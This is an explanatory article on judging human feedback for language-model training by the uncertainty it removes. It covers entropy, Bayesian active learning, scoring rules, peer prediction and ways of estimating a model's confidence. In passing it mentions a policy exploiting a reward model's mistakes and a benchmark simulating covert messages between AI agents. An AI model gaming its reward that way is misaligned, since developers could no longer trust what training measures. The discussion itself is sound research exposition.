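# Uncertainty-reducing objectives for training language models: can a model's uncertainty guide human feedback?

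## What would it mean to judge human feedback by the uncertainty it removes?

A language model learns to write by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large body of text. This teaches it to continue text plausibly but is not enough to make it answer questions in a way people find useful, so developers train it further on human judgements. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

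Human judgements take time and money, and some teach a model far more than others. A model learns little when a rater picks a sensible answer over gibberish. Statisticians have long valued an experiment by how much uncertainty it removes, and developers can likewise choose, score or reward feedback by how much it lowers a language model's uncertainty. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) comes close to stating this idea. It draws seven qualities of good feedback from a survey of 141 papers. One is informativeness, meaning how much the feedback contributes to updating the model, and the suggested measures include information gain and the drop in a reward model's uncertainty after a single piece of feedback. The paper rightly lists precision (whether the rater would say the same thing twice) and freedom from bias as separate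 qualities, since a careless click on a pair the model was unsure about can change the model a lot.

### From a comparison to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work on complex tasks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which was better. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

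With a language model, the rater compares written responses instead of clips. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One response bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warmer and suggests a single run-through followed by rest. The rater reads both and picks one.

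A reward model turns choices like this into numbers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score, r, for a prompt and a response together. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, while the higher-scoring response has a probability of 73% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm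 of the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen response. This loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

The next step is to update the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning name for the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The full objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what raters want, and a policy optimised too strongly for its scores ends up exploiting its mistakes.

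Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, by training the policy directly on the raters' choices. It defines a response's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability under the policy and its probability at the start of training, and puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula.

RLHF is now one of several training steps. Developers also fine-tune models on example answers and, in fields such as mathematics where a program can check the result, use reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly teaches models style and preferences that are hard to quantify. This makes a reward model's uncertainty harder to evaluate, because no objective check can show whether a blunt reply was better than a warm one, so it is hard to tell when the reward model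 is confident but wrong.

### Entropy, calibration and what more data can fix

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. Multiply the probability of each possible outcome by the logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Uncertainty can be measured as entropy, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes a baker who wants to know which of four flavourings the family likes best. If all four seem equally likely, the baker's uncertainty is 2 bits. If the family's ratings then rule out two flavourings and leave the other two equally likely, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the feedback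 removed 1 bit.

Before asking, the baker can only average the reduction in uncertainty over the verdicts the family might give. This average is the expected information gain. The realised gain is the reduction that follows the actual verdict, and it can be negative. If the baker was almost sure of vanilla and the family calls it abhorrent, the baker becomes less certain despite being better informed.

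Entropy describes how spread out a set of probabilities is. To judge whether the probabilities are any good, researchers look at calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Researchers can compute entropy from the model's probabilities alone, but they need questions with known answers to test calibration. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still as uncertain as possible, for example by saying 50% before every toss of a fair coin.

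Calibration applies to single tokens as well as to whole answers. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) argues that a model should get the whole next-token distribution right, including the less likely tokens, partly because a loss of diversity can compound when later models train on earlier models' output. The paper's main result is that more ambiguous distributions are harder to learn, so models have more difficulty where more uncertainty is justified.

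More data can remove reducible (epistemic) uncertainty but not irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty. If 60% of raters prefer the warm reply to the panicking speaker and 40% prefer the blunt one, more ratings will give a more precise estimate of that split, but a randomly picked rater's choice will still carry 0.97 bits of uncertainty.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the learner can find out. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that the uncertainty in a coin toss looks irreducible until someone measures the coin's exact motion. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) make the same point about conversation in *Position*. A vague request leaves irreducible uncertainty if the model has to answer at once, but reducible uncertainty if it may ask a question back. They also show that the standard definitions contradict one another. Suppose a learner has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities,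 always heads or always tails. One definition puts its reducible uncertainty at the maximum because the two hypotheses disagree totally, while another puts it near the minimum because only two hypotheses remain. Anyone who claims that feedback "reduced the model's uncertainty" therefore has to specify which uncertainty they mean and how the model could have reduced it.

### Uncertain about what?

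Judging feedback by the uncertainty it removes also requires specifying what the uncertainty was about. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the everyday request "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" as an example. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Even this small question involves at least five different unknowns.

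| Unknown | In the snake request | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | Does the reply open with a name, or with "The snake was…"? | A fixed format |
| The final answer | Holloway or Johansson? | Facts about the casts |
| The reward a rater would give | Do raters like a bare name or some background? | More ratings |
| What the user wants | Which film? | Asking the user |
| The model's own chance of being right | Does 90% confidence mean right nine times in ten? | A set of checked answers |

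Uncertainty about what the user wants and uncertainty about the answer can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has learned the cast of the 2016 film but nothing about the 1967 one. It names Johansson every time, so the entropy of its answer is zero. Then the user adds, "I mean the old cartoon." The model's uncertainty about what the user wants is gone, but its uncertainty about the answer is much higher because it now has to guess.

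Or suppose that further training teaches this model the 1967 cast, and the user has not said which film they mean. If the model then splits its probability evenly between the two names, its answer entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though it has learned a true fact. An objective that rewarded only low entropy would count that learning as a loss. Tang and colleagues found the general pattern in a set of ambiguous questions, where larger, more capable models tended to have more of the valid answers available, although even the strongest fell well short of having them all.

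Models often answer underspecified questions without finding out what the user meant. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions, some complete and some with the thing they referred to removed. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 33.7% of the incomplete questions. The error rate among attempted answers was 52.0% on these questions, up from 39.1% on the complete ones.

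### Four uses of the signal

Writers on uncertainty and feedback can mean any of four different practices, which differ most in how much of the work a person does.

The oldest use of uncertainty in RLHF is choosing what to ask. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the same comparisons, had each predict the winners of many new pairs, and sent raters the pairs where the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. They wrote that questions should ideally be chosen by the expected value of their information, but left that for later work. The uncertainty estimate decides only which pairs raters see, and the raters' choices still train the reward model in the usual way.

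One can also score feedback after it arrives, to decide how much weight it deserves or which kind to collect next. A click and a sentence may then score differently. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives an example in which a learner guesses about a coin. A reply of "match" or "miss" carries 1 bit, while a reply that the guess was too optimistic and the coin seems to favour tails can carry much more.

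A third practice is to reward the policy for seeking information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mention a user who asks for a post announcing a new postdoctoral job but doesn't specify the length, tone or audience. A policy trained this way would earn reward for asking the question whose answer should most narrow down what the user wants. The person supplies facts about what they want and doesn't need to judge or compare anything. During training, a machine can even supply those facts. Zhang, Knox and Choi, whose work Tang and colleagues review, used simulated later turns of a conversation to teach models when to clarify and when to answer.

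Rewarding the policy for being confident uses no human feedback. The reward comes from the policy's own probabilities, or from how often its sampled answers agree, so "feedback" is a loose term for it. The danger is that the policy will collapse onto one answer, whether or not it is correct.

The harm a bad uncertainty estimate does depends heavily on how the estimate is used. If it only chooses which questions raters answer, an error wastes their time and skews which examples the reward model sees, but the labels still come from people. If the estimate is the reward, training pushes the policy towards the error. So evidence that uncertainty is good for picking comparisons is weak evidence that it would make a good reward.

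### Learning, or only growing more confident

The main difficulty is that a model can lower its uncertainty either by learning something or by merely becoming more confident. Entropy doesn't distinguish between the two because its formula doesn't include the true answer.

A model that gives each answer to a yes-or-no question a 50% probability has an entropy of 1 bit. If training raises its probability for "yes" to 99%, its entropy falls to 0.08 bits, a drop of 0.92 bits whether the correct answer is yes or no. A score that does depend on the correct answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to it. This score starts at 1 bit, then falls to 0.01 bits if the answer is yes or rises to 6.6 bits if the answer is no.

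If a learner starts with sound beliefs and revises them exactly as probability theory prescribes, its predictions improve on average as its uncertainty falls. Neither condition is guaranteed for a language model trained by gradient steps. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) write, "Uncertainty alone is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model." They want an external check, such as a measurement or a human expert, though they add that this may also be imperfect.

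Human feedback is often such a check, but a comparison carries only part of what the judge knows, and the training formula may extract the wrong thing from it. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tested this with a model that describes in text what might happen after an action, such as pushing an object, and gives each outcome a probability. The model was accurate at first, with hazard estimates off by 2.4 percentage points. Further training on comparisons from a judge who always told the truth moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes outside the reference set of things that could happen. Training on the observed outcomes instead kept that shift to 1.4 points or less.

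## How much information does one piece of feedback carry?

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's entropy to what an experimenter knows before and after seeing a result. Lindley was concerned with experiments meant to learn about the world rather than to make a particular decision. Getting a rater's verdict on a model's response is an experiment of this kind, so the same calculation applies.

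### The value of asking

Suppose a language model has summarised a long document and assigns a probability of 0.9 to hypothesis H1, that the summary contains no factual error, and 0.1 to H2, that it contains one. A rater who checks the summary will be right 80% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true.

The model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, starts at 0.469 bits. The rater will report "no error" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and "error" with probability 0.26. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, then gives the model's new beliefs. A verdict of "no error" lowers the probability of an error to 3% and the entropy to 0.18 bits. A verdict of "error" raises the probability to 31% and the entropy to 0.89 bits. The average entropy after feedback, weighted by the probability of each verdict, is 0.364 bits, so the expected information gain is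 0.469 − 0.364 = 0.105 bits.

The same number comes out if one starts from the uncertainty in the verdict instead:

expected gain = entropy of the unknown − average entropy of the unknown after the answer

expected gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer given the truth

If a rater's two possible verdicts have probabilities of 74% and 26%, the verdict has an entropy of 0.827 bits. Even if it were certain whether the summary contained an error, 0.722 bits would remain, because the rater is wrong one time in five. The verdict therefore carries only 0.105 bits of information about whether the summary contains an error.

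People can usually compute the second formula, but not the first. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) point out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that the unknown is often a model's whole set of parameters, whose entropy is intractable. The first formula also requires a separate update for every possible answer to every candidate question. The second needs only the model's current beliefs and the entropy of the answers, which for a yes-or-no question is the entropy of a biased coin. Finding the best set of questions all at once is still too hard in general, so learners pick the best single question, update, and pick again.

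The number of bits a rater's verdict provides depends on the model as well as the rater. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) ties the information in an experiment to how much its likelihood ratio varies. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. For every model, a verdict of "error" from the rater in the example multiplies the odds of an error by four, and "no error" divides them by four. But the verdict gives 0.28 bits to a model that is initially 50% sure there is no error, 0.105 bits to one that is 90% sure, and 0.012 bits to one that is 99% sure.

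That last figure is misleading if the 99% is wrong. When the summary contains an error, this rater's verdict raises the log probability the model assigns to the truth by 1.17 bits on average, about a hundred times the gain calculated from the model's own probabilities. The calculated gain is therefore lowest for the feedback that would help correct a confident mistake.

This happens because the calculation uses the model's own predictions of the answers. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, the true expected reduction in uncertainty would average over the answers the world will actually give and use the learner's actual training step. In practice, people substitute the model's predictions for those answers and often an idealised Bayesian update for the training step. MacKay (1992) warned in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* that his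 criteria all assume the right hypothesis is among those considered, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

### Three scores for one answer

Once the rater has answered "error", we no longer average over the possible answers. The entropy has risen from 0.47 to 0.89 bits, so by this measure the verdict carried −0.42 bits. DeGroot's 1984 conference paper *Changes in Utility as Information* argues that someone in this position should neither regret the observation nor throw it away. An observation that spreads out a person's beliefs is just as informative as one that concentrates them, because it suggests that the earlier beliefs had settled around the wrong value.

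DeGroot's alternative is to measure how far the beliefs moved. With entropy as the underlying measure, this gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old:

divergence = sum of new × log₂(new / old)

= 0.31 × log₂(0.31 / 0.10) + 0.69 × log₂(0.69 / 0.90) = 0.24 bits

The divergence is never negative. By this measure, "error" carries about four times as much information as "no error". The model had already assigned "no error" the higher probability, so that feedback changes its prediction only a little.

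DeGroot also defines a retrospective score, which evaluates an earlier change of belief using a later belief. Once the truth is known, this score is the gain in the log-probability of the correct hypothesis, log₂(new / old), or truth gain for short. The truth gain from a verdict of "error" is +1.62 bits if there is an error and −0.38 bits if there isn't.

| | Rater answers "no error" | Rater answers "error" | Average |
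|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this verdict | 0.74 | 0.26 | |
| Entropy drop | +0.29 | −0.42 | 0.105 |
| Divergence | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| Truth gain if H1 is true | +0.11 | −0.38 | 0.105, over both hypotheses |
| Truth gain if H2 is true | −1.89 | +1.62 | |

The entropy drop and the divergence differ on every answer but have the same average. The gap between them is the sum, over the hypotheses, of (old − new) × log₂(old). If a learner follows Bayes' rule, its new belief, averaged over the possible answers, equals its old one, so the gap averages to zero. Here, 0.74 × 3% + 0.26 × 31% comes to the original 10%. Gradient training doesn't guarantee this, so for a real language model the two measures can disagree even on average.

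Neither measure depends on the truth, so both would have the same value if the rater had answered at random. The divergence is the model's own estimate of the truth gain, 0.31 × 1.62 − 0.69 × 0.38 = 0.24, and it is only as accurate as the belief that produced the 0.31.

This matters most clearly when the model starts out wrong. Suppose the summary does contain an error, and the rater reports it 80% of the time. On average, a verdict then raises the model's entropy by 0.28 bits, but it also raises the log-probability the model assigns to the truth by 0.92 bits. Anyone tracking only the entropy would conclude that the rater was making the model worse.

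### Two kinds of fifty-fifty

A developer choosing which comparisons to send to raters might start with the pairs whose outcome the reward model can't predict. Suppose the developer has an ensemble, a set of reward models that each fit the data so far in a different plausible way. For two pairs of responses, the ensemble's average prediction is a 50% chance that a rater will prefer response A to response B. Every model predicts 50% for the first pair, while for the second, half the models predict 90% and the other half 10%.

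The rater's choice has an entropy of 1 bit for both pairs. For the first pair, every member of the ensemble predicts that raters will be evenly split. Learning which member is right would leave the entropy at 1 bit, so the expected gain from the rater's choice is zero. For the second pair, learning which member is right would cut the entropy to 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. Perhaps half the ensemble predicts that raters prefer warmth and the other half that they prefer brevity, and one response in this pair is warmer while the other is briefer.

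Houlsby and colleagues named this rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). It selects questions on which the learner as a whole is unsure but each of its hypotheses is confident. Plain entropy sampling doesn't distinguish the two pairs, and it may keep selecting noisy cases where nobody could predict the answer. Counting votes has a similar flaw. If half the members predict 0.51 and half 0.49, their votes split evenly, but the rater's answer would carry only 0.0003 bits about which half is right.

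Houlsby and colleagues also extended BALD to preferences. They gave each item a hidden value and made the probability that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their values, as in the Bradley-Terry model but with a slightly different curve. A comparison is then an ordinary yes-or-no question about a pair.

BALD can be a poor forecast of how much a model's uncertainty will eventually fall. In simple simulations where the exact answer was available, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found that BALD tracked the next step's change in uncertainty about the parameters better than the long-run change in uncertainty about predictions. BALD still picked better training data than plain entropy did, probably because active learning only has to choose the next few labels well.

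### Information that changes nothing

A bit of information can be very useful or useless, depending on what someone will do with it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (DeGroot, 1962) defines information as the expected reduction in uncertainty. It leaves the measure of uncertainty open, to be derived where possible from the losses in the decision at hand. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* builds on this by defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. If the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, uncertainty is Shannon entropy, so choosing entropy as the measure means choosing that task and loss.

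If the model in the summary example only has to pick the likelier hypothesis, it will pick "no error" both before and after the rater's verdict, since the probability of no error is 97% or 69% afterwards, depending on the verdict. The verdict carries 0.105 bits on average, but it has no value for this task because it can't change the model's answer.

Suppose the stakes are different: publishing a sound summary earns 1 point, publishing a faulty one loses 4, and holding it back scores 0. Without the rater, publishing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points on average. After a verdict of "error", publishing would be worth −0.54 points, so the model should hold the summary back. Avoiding that loss makes the verdict worth 0.14 points on average. The rater and the number of bits are the same as before, but an "error" verdict now changes whether the model publishes.

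In preference training, the decision that feedback should improve is which response the policy produces. A comparison that shows whether a response deserves 6 points or 7 reduces the reward model's uncertainty, but it has no practical value if the policy would produce that response either way.

A learner can likewise gain a lot of information about a model's parameters but little about its behaviour. One of MacKay's three criteria measured the information gained about all the parameters, and BALD follows that one. Another measured the average information gained about predictions on a fixed set of inputs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which a learner needs to predict a curve only between 0 and 1 but measures it at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve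 goes to infinity, while the information gained about the stretch between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

Their remedy is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It draws inputs from those the model will have to handle and measures how much the label of a candidate example should reduce uncertainty about their labels:

EPIG = average, over target inputs and possible labels, of (entropy of the target's label − entropy of the target's label after the new label)

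For a chatbot, the target inputs would be prompts like those that users send. Feedback on a limerick in Old Norse might greatly reduce uncertainty about reward model parameters that matter only for unusual prompts, without reducing uncertainty about how to score responses to ordinary ones.

In experiments on an artificial problem with two-dimensional inputs, BALD chose examples at the far edges of the data, and its accuracy fell as the pool of candidates grew. With 100,000 candidates it did far worse than random selection, while EPIG did better than both. In another test, the learner only had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG again had a large lead, even when the researchers assumed no better sample was available and took their target inputs from the mixed pool. None of these experiments involved language models. Irrelevant data should cause BALD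 the same problem in a large, messy collection of prompts, but the size of EPIG's advantage may differ.

Reward models have a similar problem. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues observe that different parameters can produce the same behaviour and some parameters matter for only a few of the things a reward model will judge. A rule based on parameter uncertainty gives all parameters equal weight. They instead propose sampling pairs of reward functions that fit the answers so far, then choosing the question that should bring the two functions in each pair closest together in how they rank or compare behaviour.

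One of their tests came close to a language-model setting. They learned a reward for writing quality from comments on a Reddit veterinary-advice forum and tested it on a philosophy forum. Questions chosen for agreement in behaviour gave a reward that transferred better than did questions chosen for parameter gain. But they simulated the raters with a formula, and the reward was a weighted sum of features such as sentiment and readability, which is much simpler than a neural reward model.

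The same idea applies to feedback other than labels and comparisons. In *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016) asked experts which features matter for a prediction, such as which words in a review point to a high rating. Their method picks the feature for which the expert's answer should change the predictions most, measured by the expected divergence between the predictions before and after the answer. In simulations with ten training examples and up to 200 features, this reduced errors quickly. When the method asked about features in random order, errors in the largest problems were still high after 50 answers.

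### Could developers pay raters by the bit?

If a verdict's value can be measured in bits, developers could try paying raters by the bit. This would reward careful checking on hard cases and pay little for clicks that give the model no information. It would also give raters a reason to learn what raises the score, and the three measures differ greatly in what raises it. The table shows the average pay per verdict in the summary example, assuming that the model's 90% estimate is accurate and that the model treats every rater as honest and 80% reliable.

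| What the rater does | Paid by entropy drop | Paid by divergence | Paid by truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Always answers "no error" | 0.29 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Always answers "error" | −0.42 | 0.24 | −0.18 |

A rater paid by entropy drop can earn nearly three times as much as an honest rater by always agreeing with the model without reading anything. Five such answers lower the probability the model assigns to an error from 10% to about 0.01%. Paying by divergence instead rewards contradicting the model. Only payment by truth gain makes both automatic agreement and automatic contradiction lose money, and it requires someone to eventually find out the truth.

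Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a payment scheme of this last kind. It builds on proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting an honest probability and which developers can also use as training rewards. In a market scoring rule there is one current forecast, and anyone may change it. Whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. In the logarithmic version the payment is

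b × log₂(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

where b sets how much money a bit is worth. This is the truth gain. Someone who moves the probability of an error from 10% to 31% receives 1.62b if there is an error and pays 0.38b if there is none. Someone who leaves the forecast alone receives nothing.

When many people take part, each payment cancels part of the one before, so the total depends only on the first and last forecasts. If the sponsor starts from its own beliefs and accepts the final forecast, its expected cost is proportional to the difference in entropy between the two. In the summary example, the sponsor should expect to pay at most 0.47b, however many raters take part. Expected entropy reduction is therefore a sound basis for the sponsor's budget in Hanson's scheme, while who gets paid depends on the truth.

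The scheme limits what traders can extract as a group, but individuals can still exploit it. Someone who gains if a faulty summary is published may accept a small loss to push the forecast the wrong way. Someone who can trade twice may mislead others first and profit by correcting them. A rater who knows the model's habits can also earn money without reading any summaries. If 20% of summaries contain errors and the model always starts at 10%, moving every forecast to 20% earns 0.06b per summary, even though the model needs that correction only once. A practical obstacle is that raters must be willing to pay when they are wrong.

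Often there is never a known correct answer to check a rater's report against, as with the warm and blunt replies to the panicking speaker. Peer prediction avoids the need for one by paying raters according to how well their reports predict other raters' reports.

Suppose two raters, each 80% reliable, independently check the same summary. A rater who finds an error should raise the probability that the other will report one from 0.26 to 0.38. A logarithmic peer payment for reporting "error" is then log₂(0.38 / 0.26) = 0.56 bits if the other rater agrees and −0.27 bits otherwise. For a rater who has found an error, reporting it earns 0.05 bits on average, while falsely reporting "no error" loses 0.05, so the payment weakly favors honesty. Over all cases, an honest rater earns an average of 0.02 bits per summary. This is about a fifth of what the truth-based payment offers, because the other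 rater makes mistakes and their report is a less accurate check than the truth.

If both raters collude to report "error" every time, each scores 0.56 bits per summary, nearly thirty times the score for honest reporting, and neither can do better by breaking the agreement alone. Even without collusion, if raters all prefer long answers or all miss the same kind of mistake, their reports will predict one another well for reasons unrelated to quality.

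Peer prediction used to work only for simple reports such as multiple-choice answers or numbers. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, extended it to written reviews by having a language model read one review and estimate how probable another reviewer's text is. They proved that, if the model's predictions are accurate enough, honest and careful reviewing is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer gains much by deviating while the others stay honest. A reviewer might instead paste in a fluent machine-written review that repeats what any reader would mention. Of the two mechanisms they propose, the one that uses a synopsis penalised machine-written reviews more effectively. The guarantee still depends on the predictor, so a reviewer who learns which phrases it overrates could cheat by using them.

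*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models' answers. Its evaluation scored three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the only expert. Larger models received higher scores across 85 subject areas, and the scores rose with accuracy. The theory predicts this only for models trained on the peer-prediction reward, and these models had not been. It is encouraging that a weak judge could rank stronger models, but the three Llama models are closely related, and peer prediction cannot detect a mistake that they all share.

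### Critiques, rewrites and preferences

Developers can also ask which kind of feedback carries the most information. In *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Yu, Lin and colleagues compared three kinds on answers from Vicuna-7B, a small open model. GPT-3.5 acted as the rater. It either critiqued an answer, which Vicuna then revised, or rewrote the answer itself, or picked the better of two Vicuna answers. The researchers turned each result into a pair of responses, one better and one worse.

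For every pair of responses, the researchers calculated an information gain by taking the entropy of the choice between the two under Vicuna's own probabilities and subtracting its entropy under an "optimal" model. They built the optimal model by raising the probability of responses that received high scores from OpenAssist, a separate reward model. In a pilot, they sorted 500 problems by perplexity, a measure of how improbable Vicuna's answer was under its own probabilities, averaged per token. Critiques did slightly better than the other types of feedback on the third of problems with the lowest perplexity, rewrites did best on the middle third, and preferences did best on the highest third.

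They then assigned feedback by this rule to 30,000 problems and trained on it. GPT-4 rated the answers of the model trained with direct preference optimisation 4.16 out of 5 on average. Using preferences for every problem gave 3.78, and assigning the three kinds at random gave 3.69. Collecting all three kinds for every problem gave 3.59, although it used three times as much feedback. Six language-processing researchers also preferred the mixed-feedback model in 51% of comparisons and the preferences-only model in 19%, with the rest tied.

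This is good evidence that matching the kind of feedback to the problem helped in this setting. It is weaker evidence that information gain was the reason, because the study measures the drop in entropy, which is negative when feedback makes a confidently wrong model less certain. For example, if Vicuna gives 90% to the worse response and the reward model's correction brings the two level, that is a large improvement, but the measured drop is −0.53 bits. Reducing all feedback to pairs also caps the drop at 1 bit, so the measure doesn't count what a detailed critique explains.

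The reward model, OpenAssist, is another weak point because it both defined the "optimal" model in the pilot and supplied the study's main automatic score. The chosen assignment scored 1.010 on that measure. Using preferences for low-perplexity problems, critiques for the middle ones and rewrites for high-perplexity ones came second with 0.890, and the worst assignment scored 0.665. The human comparisons avoid this circularity, but they tested only the finished method, so they can't show whether the pilot ranked the kinds of feedback correctly. A ranking for human raters would also have to account for effort, since choosing between two answers takes a person far less time than rewriting one.

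## How is a language model's uncertainty estimated, and how accurate are the estimates?

Every gain calculated so far starts from a probability, such as the 90% that the model gave to an error-free summary. A language model directly supplies probabilities only for its next token. Developers have to estimate its uncertainty about anything larger, such as a fact or a rater's choice, and each of the usual methods misses something.

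### Counting wordings and counting meanings

The cheapest estimate is token entropy, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. For an answer of L tokens, the average is

mean token entropy = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L) / L

This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But it mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to word it. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses the capital of France as an example. A model might write "Paris" half the time and "The capital is Paris" the other half. Its first token then has 1 bit of entropy, although both responses give the same answer. Averaging can also hide uncertainty about the answer. If a model gives eight years equal probability, the entropy is 3 bits, but the mean over a 50-token sentence is only 0.06 bits if all the other tokens are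 certain.

Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty about what the answer is, excluding its uncertainty about how to word it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked who voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book*:

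| Answer | Times | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway" | 4 | Holloway |
| "It was Sterling Holloway" | 3 | Holloway |
| "Holloway voiced the snake" | 1 | Holloway |
| "Scarlett Johansson" | 2 | Johansson |

The entropy is 1.85 bits over the four wordings and 0.72 bits over the two meanings, where eight answers share one meaning and two share the other. The remaining 1.13 bits are uncertainty about phrasing.

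Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings takes extra computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and it proposes a Bayesian estimate to reduce the computation. Small samples can also miss uncertainty. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, ten samples have a 35% chance of missing the second answer, and a count of the different answers would then show no uncertainty.

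Semantic entropy, like any entropy, misses a mistake that the model makes every time. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods share this weakness, because they measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, not whether the answers are correct.

### Asking the model

Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave the model each question and the answer it had produced, then asked for the probability that the answer was right. The paper scored this and 15 other estimators partly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

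On questions with a single correct answer, the stated confidence of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.921, while the best of the other estimators scored 0.794. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence scored 0.691, the lowest of the 16 estimators. Larger models therefore seem better at stating their confidence, but the stated number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and nothing makes it match the model's accuracy unless developers train for that.

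A good ranking also doesn't guarantee accurate percentages. Ordinary test questions can't show whether "70%" was the right probability for a particular case, because each case has only one outcome. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses simulations of peer review, credit risk and covert messages between AI agents, in which the exact probability is known. Each simulation produces a short memo about a case that leaves out some of the facts that decide the outcome. The researchers gave 16 models 25 labelled examples per case and measured how far the models' probabilities diverged from the true ones. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the other two.

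More evidence didn't always make a model's probabilities more accurate. On peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence from the truth was 0.199 nats with no examples (a nat is 1.44 bits), equivalent to estimating 79% when the true probability is 50%. With 50 examples it rose to 0.411 nats, equivalent to estimating 87%, even though the labels were true and came from the right simulation. Luna did improve on credit risk, and its results varied a lot between runs.

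### Disagreement among reward models

To choose which comparisons to show raters, developers need to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about which option a rater will choose. They commonly do this by measuring how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees, as Christiano and colleagues did for robots and Atari games.

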